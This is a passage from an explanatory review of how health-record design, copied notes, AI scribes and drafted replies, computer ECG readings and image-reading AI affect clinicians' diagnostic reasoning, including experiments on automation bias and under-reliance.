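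The check is imprecise. After adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism within 30 days in 1.2% of labelled patients and 1.1% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the labelled patients' risk could have been about a fifth lower. Even that difference would not seem to justify the fall in testing, which was about a third. Less testing also leaves more embolisms undiagnosed, so the true rate among labelled patients may have been higher than the recorded one.

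The evidence of delayed diagnosis is weaker. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.05% of labelled patients and 0.24% of the others. About 4,400 visits had the label, so 0.05% is only about two patients, compared with about eleven at the higher rate. The researchers assumed that any embolism found within 30 days had been present at the visit, though some clots may have formed later. They did not know whether the delay harmed anyone, and thought that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

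A vignette study is better at isolating the cause. In the eye-tracking experiment, the researchers chose which cases came with a wrong suggestion, so the suggestion must explain the difference in accuracy. Triage nurses don't assign labels at random. A nurse may write "heart failure" because she recognises a patient who comes in every month, or because the patient has said "it's my heart failure again". The patient may then tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor would be responding to the patient rather than the screen. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. A hospital could run one by having its triage form accept only symptoms in some weeks and any wording in others.

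### Copied text and information overload

A label can also spread through a record when people copy it. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed more than 104 million notes, containing about 33 billion words, and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text. About half of the duplicated text came from the note writer's own earlier notes and half from other people's. Doctors at all levels of training, nurses and therapists all duplicated text.

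Much of this copying is harmless. A list of past operations should be the same from one visit to the next, and retyping it would introduce new mistakes. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as an adaptation to systems that give people no better way to keep information at hand. Their count does not measure how much of the copied text was out of date or wrong.

Repeating a diagnosis in the record can make it look confirmed. If one doctor writes "shortness of breath due to heart failure" and clinicians copy the phrase into nine later notes, a later reader may mistake one judgement for ten independent ones. A tentative diagnosis can then become established without any new evidence.

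In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians, trainees and students at one academic centre about copying passages and carrying whole notes forward. The interviewees valued both tools for saving time and helping them communicate, but they also described errors and risks to patients. Some were distressed about copying but believed they had to do it to meet their organisation's documentation requirements. All had volunteered after an earlier survey, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

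Part of the pressure comes from payment. Miller and colleagues point out that US hospitals are paid according to the diagnoses they document, which rewards completeness over clarity. In 2021 the federal government stopped requiring a full written history and examination to justify the fee for an office visit, but studies found that doctors spent only slightly less time on documentation afterward.

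Long, repetitive notes add to information overload, which means having more information than one can sort through in the time available. Most of the evidence about overload comes from asking doctors. In *When better data meets better design*, Merriweather, Lyytinen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 564 US physicians across many specialties. Those who felt more overloaded reported higher cognitive load (a correlation of 0.42), and those who found their system easier to use reported lower load (−0.33). The researchers also cite a national survey of 8,274 physicians that gave record systems an average usability score of 45.9 out of 100, equivalent to a failing grade.

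Merriweather and colleagues go further and argue that better data increases useful load, the effort of thinking about the patient, while better screens reduce wasted load. The survey supports this only weakly. Their model has a single measure of cognitive load, so the division into two kinds is their interpretation. On its own, better data was associated with slightly lower load. It was associated with higher load only after the model accounted for usability, which was closely correlated with data quality. Because the survey was taken at one time, it also cannot show whether hard-to-use systems overload doctors or whether overloaded doctors rate their systems worse.

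### Writing down uncertainty

A diagnosis often starts as a suspicion, and record systems make suspicions awkward to enter. Miller and colleagues note that no diagnostic code exists for "I don't know". A doctor who thinks a breathless patient probably has heart failure but might have a clot still has to choose a code. Choosing "heart failure" would overstate the doctor's certainty, but "shortness of breath" would leave out both suspected causes. Drop-down lists have the same problem because they have no place to record reasons for doubting the listed answers.

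Doctors use free text to express doubt. Miller and colleagues describe a review that looked for uncertainty in notes. It counted direct signs, such as question marks, lists of possible diagnoses and words like "probably", and indirect signs, such as a visit that ended without a diagnosis or with requests for several tests. Reviewers could identify uncertainty this way with only moderate reliability. If reviewers who are looking for doubt often disagree about whether it is there, a hurried doctor on the next shift is likely to miss some of it.

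The doctors Ventres and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that computer notes were concise but lacked the depth of dictated ones. Because everyone used the same templates and stock phrases, the notes had begun to look alike. Uniform notes are quick to scan, but they make it harder to spot a patient with an unusual story.

Writing a note is also part of working out what is wrong. *Clinical documentation* (2012), a time-and-motion study, found that clinicians writing notes constantly switched between looking up data, reading, returning to the note and summarising what they thought. The researchers concluded that writing a note is mainly a way of bringing information together, but that most record systems support it as if the clinician already knew what to say and only had to type it. Some clinicians get round this with paper. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System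 use*, a physician described writing down a few keywords during the ward round, then sitting at a desk to think about them before entering anything in the computer.

### What records do better than paper

None of this means that doctors reasoned better with paper charts, which could be illegible or in another building. *Evaluation of Electronic Medical Record (EMR) at Large Urban Primary Care Sexual Health Centre* compared about 150 paper notes with about 150 electronic ones from the same clinic. Auditors could fully decipher 89% of the paper notes and all of the electronic ones. The electronic notes were longer (an average of 113 words, against 65), but the auditors took about as long to understand them (37 seconds, against 36). They rated the quality of the history, examination and management much the same in both.

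These results are some evidence against the claim that computers make notes worse, but they come from a clinic with short, focused visits, where a template is most likely to suit the problem. A 37-second note also differs from the record of someone with six chronic diseases, so the results may not apply to such patients.

Electronic records also bring together results from different dates. A kidney test result that is normal today may still be much worse than last year's, and a graph makes the change obvious. In an early experiment, doctors predicted their patients' future symptoms and test results better when they had a computer flowsheet that summarised past data. Doctors can also read electronic records from different places. Clinicians told Ventres and colleagues that patients who saw an unfamiliar doctor would now get care closer to what their usual doctor would have given, because both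 doctors could read the same notes.

Software can also search thousands of records for signs that someone has missed a diagnosis. Miller and colleagues call these searches electronic trigger tools. A hospital might look for every patient who had a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray and no scan or specialist visit in the following month, then ask a clinician to review those charts. With paper records, this would require pulling every file. These searches give clinicians a second chance to follow up when a doctor has overlooked the original notification.

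### Experiments that change the display

If layout affects reasoning, clinicians should give different answers when they see the same patients on different screens. Ahmed, Chandra and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The effect of two different electronic health record user interfaces on intensive care provider task load, errors of cognition, and performance*. Twenty intensive-care doctors reviewed the records of patients who were said to be bleeding and answered questions about them. Each doctor used the hospital's standard system for four patients and, for four others, a new display that grouped the most important data by organ system.

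Doctors made a median of 0.5 errors with the new display and two with the standard one. They also worked faster with the new display, taking a median of 93 seconds rather than 145 for the first patient, and rated the task as less demanding. Because each doctor used both displays, differences in skill between doctors cannot explain the results.

The new display not only had a different layout but also showed about 100 data points per patient, compared with about 1,000 in the standard record, so the benefit may have come largely from leaving data out. That works when the designers know what the doctor will ask. In this experiment, the patients were all supposed to be bleeding, and the questions had definite answers in the chart. A display designed for heart failure would clearly show the breathless woman's weight, diuretics and heart ultrasound, but might well omit her knee operation. Filtering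 the record this way can reduce errors when patients have the expected disease and still increase them when they have a different one.

Cheng and Senathirajah (2023), in *Using Clinical Data Visualizations in Electronic Health Record User Interfaces*, gave 15 medical students a display that plotted a patient's measurements around a circle, with a ring marking the normal range. Students who trained with many quick exposures later diagnosed cases faster than those who had fewer, longer ones (14 seconds per case against 19), but their accuracy did not differ significantly. All the students used the same display, so the experiment compares training methods and cannot establish that the circle is better than an ordinary screen. The only possible answers were combinations of two related conditions, and 12 of the students also wanted to see the actual numbers.

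Very few studies follow the effects of a record's design through to diagnostic error. Patel and colleagues looked at how doctors organised information, Steinkamp and colleagues counted words, and Merriweather and colleagues asked doctors how they felt. Ahmed and colleagues measured wrong answers to questions about a chart, which are quite different from missed diagnoses. The triage study comes closest, but it concerns a few words in the record rather than its design. Miller and colleagues cite work that associates poor usability with diagnostic errors, and incident reports also attribute some of these errors to record systems, but neither source gives a rate.

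A study now under way could narrow the gap. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare two leading record systems. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 81 intensive-care clinicians as they reviewed the records of four simulated patients, then asked them five questions about each patient. They intend to treat few eye fixations as a sign of lost concentration, but a clear screen might also need few fixations, so the number of correct answers will be easier to interpret. Each clinician used their own hospital's system, so any difference between the systems could partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

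### Notes, summaries and replies written by AI

Language models now write some of the text that clinicians used to write. An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician checks and signs. Other tools summarize long charts or draft replies to patients' messages. These tools can affect a diagnosis even when they don't suggest one, because the next doctor will reason from the text they produce.

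Scribes seem to relieve doctors of some work. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians reported that they could look up an old problem while the patient was describing it, or check a medicine without stopping the conversation. One remarked, "You don't even realize how much cognitive load you carry". If they are right, scribes could partly reverse what Ventres and colleagues saw, which was doctors typing instead of listening. But this evidence comes from doctors' own reports, and people are not always good at judging whether they used their freed attention to think about the patient.

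Miller and colleagues warn that AI-generated notes may be inaccurate, inconsistent or biased. Clinicians who check a draft right after the visit can compare it with their memory, so false statements should be fairly easy to notice. As with other tools, omissions are harder to catch, because clinicians have to recall what the patient said when the draft doesn't prompt them.

Summaries of charts are even harder to check, because doctors ask for them to avoid reading the chart, and only the chart can show what a summary left out. Summaries could help a great deal with overload and copied text, and Miller and colleagues expect them to help clinicians find information faster. But a summary also inherits the faults of its sources. If ten notes repeat one doctor's guess, a model that gives weight to repetition may present it as the settled diagnosis. If the breathless woman's doctor had read a summary,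 it would have included the knee operation only if the software had read the scanned letter and treated it as relevant.

There is more research on drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of them, all published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated messages or real ones with the patient's identity removed. When hospitals tried the tools in practice, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

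Researchers often measure how much clinicians edit drafts by edit distance, the number of changes between the draft and the message sent. A high edit distance does not show that a clinician checked the draft carefully, because a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. To find out whether clinicians catch errors, researchers have to plant errors in the drafts.

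In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and only one doctor addressed all four errors. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting, but they also had fewer messages and interruptions than on an ordinary day. Sending a faulty draft is a commission error like those Skitka's students made, though here the tool supplied finished text rather than an instruction.

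Good writing probably makes such errors harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies written by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability but no different for accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes and write at least as smoothly, so readers will have even less reason to suspect the occasional wrong draft.

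If a doctor works out the diagnosis by writing the note, having software write it might impair that reasoning, even when the note is perfectly accurate. Clinicians in England who used an ambient scribe raised this concern in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. The software struggled to capture the reasoning behind their questions, so several began to explain their thinking aloud during the visit. Some thought this was good practice and made their reasoning clearer to the patient and easier for the software to capture. Others found it disruptive. A doctor might also write down a suspicion of cancer but hesitate to mention it in front of the patient before there is much reason to.

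A few of the English clinicians found that rereading a summary they had written themselves brought the consultation and diagnosis back to mind, but rereading an automated one did not. They expected this to make automated summaries less useful at the next visit. It could matter most when a diagnosis emerges slowly and the doctor has to connect today's complaint with something slightly odd from three months ago.

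These are impressions from interviews, and they contrast with the reports of reduced load. Both could be true if scribes help doctors listen during the visit but leave them with a weaker memory of it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning visits to a scribe or to the doctor's own typing, then asking the doctors a few weeks later what they had considered and ruled out, and comparing their diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

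## Experiments with computer readings, risk scores and image-reading AI

A tool's influence is hard to measure on a ward because patients whose doctors receive one kind of advice usually differ from patients whose doctors receive another. Researchers remove this difference in experiments by giving clinicians a set of cases whose right answers are already known and comparing the clinicians' answers with and without advice. The cases are written descriptions in a vignette study and images in a reader study.

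To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong, and a good tool produces too few. If software misreads one scan in 20, a radiologist who reads 40 scans will see about two of its errors. Some researchers therefore invent the advice and attribute it to a computer, which lets them attach a wrong answer to any case. Others run a real tool and select many cases on which it failed. The real tool's errors are more lifelike, but they often occur in hard cases that clinicians would also have got wrong without it. To measure how much harm the advice did, researchers therefore also need unaided readings of the same cases.

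Those readings can come from other clinicians or from the same ones at another time. Using the same clinicians removes differences in skill, but they sometimes change their answers on a second look even without advice.

### Diagnostic programs, electrocardiograms and drug alerts

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two real differential-diagnosis programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, without planting errors. The 216 participants, at three US academic medical centres, were senior doctors, residents and final-year students in equal numbers. For each of nine difficult cases based on real patients, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs and then wrote the list again.

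The right diagnosis was on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they consulted a diagnostic program and 45.4% afterwards. Participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0%) and dropped it in 117 (6.0%), which was about 15% of the right diagnoses they had started with. Nobody revised a list without a program, so some of the gains and losses could have come from simply reconsidering the case. Quick Medical Reference helped more than ILIAD, although it covered fewer diseases (623 against 920).

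Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, often come with a computer's interpretation. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai and colleagues (2003) asked 30 residents to interpret ten tracings, some with the computer's reading and some without. Residents identified 55% of findings correctly with the readings and 49% without them. When the computer was wrong, residents made the same error 68% of the time if they had seen its reading and 35% of the time if they had not. About half of the apparent deference therefore arose because the same tracings were hard for both people and software to read.

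Wrong advice can also change treatment without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case and an electrocardiogram. Some of the electrocardiograms carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading did not significantly affect how the residents interpreted the electrocardiogram, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others.

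The difference persisted among residents who had themselves read the tracing as showing ischaemia, with 54% of those given the computer reading recommending the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. Perhaps seeing the same reading from the computer made them more confident in their own. If so, experiments that ask only for a diagnosis will underestimate the harm from wrong advice. But this result comes from a single electrocardiogram.

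In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which found both omission and commission errors, a pharmacist rated one of the nine planted drug errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. Across 360 scenarios per condition, students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones. If students behaved the same way whatever the mix of correct and wrong alerts, alerts would have reduced total errors as long as they were wrong in fewer than about 40% of scenarios.

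Some students also overrode correct alerts, often because the dangerous drug treated the patient's condition or the patient was already taking it.

### Wrong advice from AI

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters if doctors believe that advice comes from a machine. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

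Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from a machine. But the supposed source did not significantly affect anyone's diagnostic accuracy, and wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under either label. This is evidence against a bias specifically towards automated advice. It is not conclusive, because radiologists who acted on their ratings should have followed the supposed AI less.

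Each radiologist saw only two pieces of wrong advice. About 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28% did so neither time. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, we would expect about a quarter in each group, which is close to these results. The figures therefore don't show that some radiologists are gullible and others critical.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the largest effects, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

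| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No radiologists rated the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging pointed out. The table therefore compares results with correct and incorrect suggestions. Part of each gap comes from the help the correct suggestions gave, so the gaps don't show how much worse the radiologists did with incorrect suggestions than they would have done alone. The first column also shows some under-reliance, since even the least experienced group rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

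Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include unaided cases in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians might have noticed this pattern over many patients, but each participant saw only a few vignettes. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that a biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

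### Cancers the software missed

The experiments on X-rays and mammogram ratings gave readers a wrong answer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens when software fails to point out a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI tool, which marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 normal mammograms.

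On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to between five and six. The readers also moved their gaze slightly less while looking at these images, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This fits the idea that they searched less thoroughly when the software had marked nothing, though a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems small compared with losing nearly half their detections.

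Readers did better with AI even on normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% when they read them alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI, although the software had put three marks on the image, scored 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps a low score reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have worried them.

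Both changes were towards suspecting fewer women of cancer. Everyone read without AI first, so the readers might simply have become less cautious the second time. However, according to Sánchez, their gaze changed only on images where the AI was wrong, which counts against this explanation.

Narrower attention is sometimes useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support detected cancer better, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Looking where the software points is efficient when it has marked the cancer, but it leaves the reader without an independent search when the software has missed one.

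### Pathologists and averaged judgements

Some clinical judgements are numbers, so a clinician can move an estimate part of the way towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This estimate helps determine whether a genetic test of the tumour will be reliable, because a test on a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

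The experts judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI model. The researchers had trained the model on one set of breast-cancer images but also used it on images from other sources, including bowel cancers. About half of its predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the predictions.

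Rosbach and colleagues also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because a common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assisted readings (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side moved to the wrong side in line with the AI. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure the tool did slightly more harm than good, though it reduced the average error. Experts may also cross the line by chance when they repeat an estimate after two weeks, and without a second round of unaided readings we cannot tell how many of the 38 did so.

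A common way to measure partial deference is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues estimated weights of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate. They call this anchoring on the AI, but note that giving each source about half the weight is sensible if the two are about equally accurate and make independent errors. Advice can cause harm even when the expert gives it a reasonable weight. If the true figure in the example is 20%, an expert who gives the AI a weight of 0.44 will end up at about 38%, on the wrong side of the threshold.

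### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

In most of these experiments, clinicians never learn whether the advice was right. In practice they sometimes find out, when a patient recovers or fails to, so they might learn to distrust a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug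 worked in each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

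The labels shaped the evidence that the physicians saw. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three or so left untreated were too few to judge the drug's effect in this group. The physicians could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

The physicians' rating of 47 for the useless drug in "barely sensitive" patients is harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 19 of these patients untreated and saw around 13 of them recover, about the same proportion as among those treated.

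It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, in which they did not attribute the labels to AI. Only the first of the new experiments measured physicians' trust in the AI and attitudes towards it, and these did not predict how they used the drug. People also overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. And the physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on, because the disease and the drug were imaginary. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an official-looking classification may be reasonable in that position, but they think the physicians' final ratings should have reflected the recoveries they saw.

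### When clinicians discount good advice

In other experiments, clinicians gave AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and extra patient information for others. The extra information improved their performance, but the AI predictions, on average, did not. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as evidence independent of their own judgement.

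The second mistake is a kind of double counting. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that looks like pneumonia, and software trained on similar images flags the same shadow. Both may have misread an overlapping rib, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between, say, an X-ray and a blood test.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of under-reliance on AI. The researchers gave 372 Danish primary-care physicians vignettes of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, received one more piece of information and estimated again. Some saw the result of a urine dipstick, a quick test they used routinely, while others saw an equally accurate AI prediction. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about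 a third largely ignored the AI.

Statistics can show how far the physicians should have changed their estimates. According to figures that Huang and colleagues cite, the main dipstick test detects 81% of infections and is negative in 58% of people without one. A doctor who thinks there is a 50% chance of infection should therefore raise that estimate to about 66% after a positive result and lower it to about 25% after a negative one, which is a larger change. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to a positive AI prediction but too little to a negative one, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

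Huang and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes counted the same evidence twice, though they could give the AI too little weight in other situations. Physicians sometimes saw a dipstick result next to an AI prediction that already took it into account. Even though they were told this, the dipstick influenced them almost as much as new information would have.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gaube and colleagues, who found that an AI label made no difference to accuracy. But Gaube and colleagues compared AI with an unknown colleague, while Huang and colleagues compared it with a test that physicians had used for years. The Danish physicians had also committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's. Familiarity with an older test and making an estimate first could both reduce the influence of a new tool.

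Clinicians can also be more likely to correct a machine's error than a person's. In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram, and the second may see the first one's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. One possible reason is that human first readers tend to make mistakes on images that the second reader also finds hard, while some of the AI's errors are obvious to a person. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

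Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore coexist, even in one person. A clinician who generally gives a good tool too little weight still gives it some, and will sometimes accept its wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them and under-reliance in others. These counts cannot show which is more common, because researchers who plant many errors in a tool's advice are looking for over-reliance.

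### Experience, time pressure and task

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice about twice as often as inexperienced ones. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the cases with wrong advice, while less specialised physicians misdiagnosed about 62%. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of practice relied on the AI less, although only two of the 28 participants had practised for under five years. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia University paper on an experiment with language-model advice, describes medical students as more deferential to errors than experienced doctors.

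Novices also have more to gain from good advice. Students benefited most from the diagnostic programs that Friedman and colleagues tested. People who are often wrong should defer more often, so it may be partly sensible that novices defer more than experts. The difference also matters less as a tool improves. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced group read about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 71%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and each group had responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the figures would have been about 77% and 80%.

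Experience may protect less against omission errors. The screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment had a median of 14 years' experience, yet they missed many more of the cancers that the AI failed to mark. Experts can recognise a wrong verdict on something they are looking at, but their expertise cannot help with a part of the image they have barely examined. This remains a guess, because no experiment here compared novices and experts on both kinds of error.

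There is less evidence about time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts moved to the wrong side of the 25% line as often with the countdown as without it, 19 times in 280 readings. But their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, against 19 without it, and the weight they gave to the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A countdown is a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where pressure comes from the number of patients waiting. The interruptions in the prescribing experiment had no detectable effect, but students came back to a half-finished order on the screen, which reminded them where they were. So far, these medical experiments give only weak support to the attention theory's prediction that competing demands should make over-reliance worse.

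The effect of the task is harder to judge because researchers report their results in different ways. Friedman and colleagues found that people abandoned a right answer in 6% of all cases, and Rosbach and colleagues found 7%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 6% to 11% across several specialties. The fall of 32 percentage points in the eye-tracking experiment is larger because it applies only to the 14 cancers that the AI missed. Across all 60 mammograms, it is also about 7%. These rates agree partly by coincidence, because they depend on how many errors the researchers planted.

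The comparison is fairer within a single experiment, and the eye-tracking results fit the idea that people rely more on software when its output is harder to check. Readers dismissed many of the false marks, which are quick to check, but when the software had missed a cancer, they did much worse than they did without it. The prescribing experiment does not show the same contrast. Students often obeyed false alerts that they could easily have checked, perhaps because withholding a drug felt like the safe choice.

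### How often such errors would happen in practice

Sánchez states the main objection to these experiments, which is that the advice is wrong far more often than advice from real systems and the participants' answers have no consequences. On this view, the experiments show that bad advice can mislead clinicians, but not how often it does so at work. Lyell and colleagues say the same of their own results.

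| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Half of the scenarios with alerts | Invented |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | Invented |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | Invented |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Real tool, selected cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half had large errors | Real tool, partly unfamiliar images |
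| Vinas and colleagues | All labels uninformative | Invented |

For mammography, we can estimate how far the experiments depart from practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, based on 115,973 mammograms from English screening services and 39 months of follow-up. These figures imply about 8 missed cancers and about 56 false alarms for every 1,000 women. The mammograms in the eye-tracking experiment contained the equivalent of 233 of each per 1,000, so missed cancers were about 30 times as common there as in screening, and false alarms about four times as common.

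The software missed 35% of cancers in the experiment and 46% in the screening data, so the experiment did not seem to exaggerate the miss rate, though the tools were different and many of the cancers in the long follow-up may have been invisible at first. The experiment mainly exaggerated how often a reader meets a cancer. If readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on all the cancers that the software missed, they would overlook between two and three more per 1,000 women than they would without the software. The true figure is probably lower, because readers in the experiment had found 71% of the cancers that the software missed when they worked unaided, whereas human first readers in the screening data found only 44% of all cancers. Any such loss also has to be weighed against the cancers that the software helps readers to find, which only screening trials can measure.

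Planting many errors can also make clinicians look less susceptible than they are. People who keep seeing a tool fail become suspicious of it, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which trust fell sharply after errors even though the tool was performing as expected. Lyell and colleagues cite work by Bailey and Scerbo suggesting that people monitor highly reliable automation less well. A radiologist who has seen software be right 300 times in a row may be less likely to catch its next error than a participant who has just seen it fail on three images out of ten. So although these experiments include more errors than clinicians meet in practice, they may underestimate the chance that a clinician will miss any one of them.

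As in the experiment with drafted replies to patients, the artificial setting could distort the results in either direction. Participants have no real patient to protect, but they know someone is studying their decisions. In practice, clinicians have other chances to catch an error, such as talking to the patient, comparing old images or asking a colleague, but most of these experiments allow none of them.

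*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on errors that arose in the care of real patients, rather than errors planted for an experiment. It covers electrocardiograms from primary care in one Swedish region, where software had diagnosed one of these two irregular heart rhythms in 988 patients. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them (9%). Doctors failed to correct 36 of the 89 wrong diagnoses (40%), and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs that they did not need.

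The risk to an individual patient was much smaller, since only 3.6% of the software's diagnoses were both wrong and uncorrected, and 1.2% led to unnecessary treatment. The Swedish figures also don't show how many of the 36 errors the software caused, because some of the doctors might have misread the same tracings without it, as Tsai's residents did about a third of the time. The researchers started with patients the software had diagnosed, so they could not count those whose irregular rhythm it had missed.

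## Experiments with language models as diagnostic advisers

In the first well-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic adviser, the model did far better than doctors when it worked alone but barely improved the scores of the doctors who used it.

### The puzzle of the first trial

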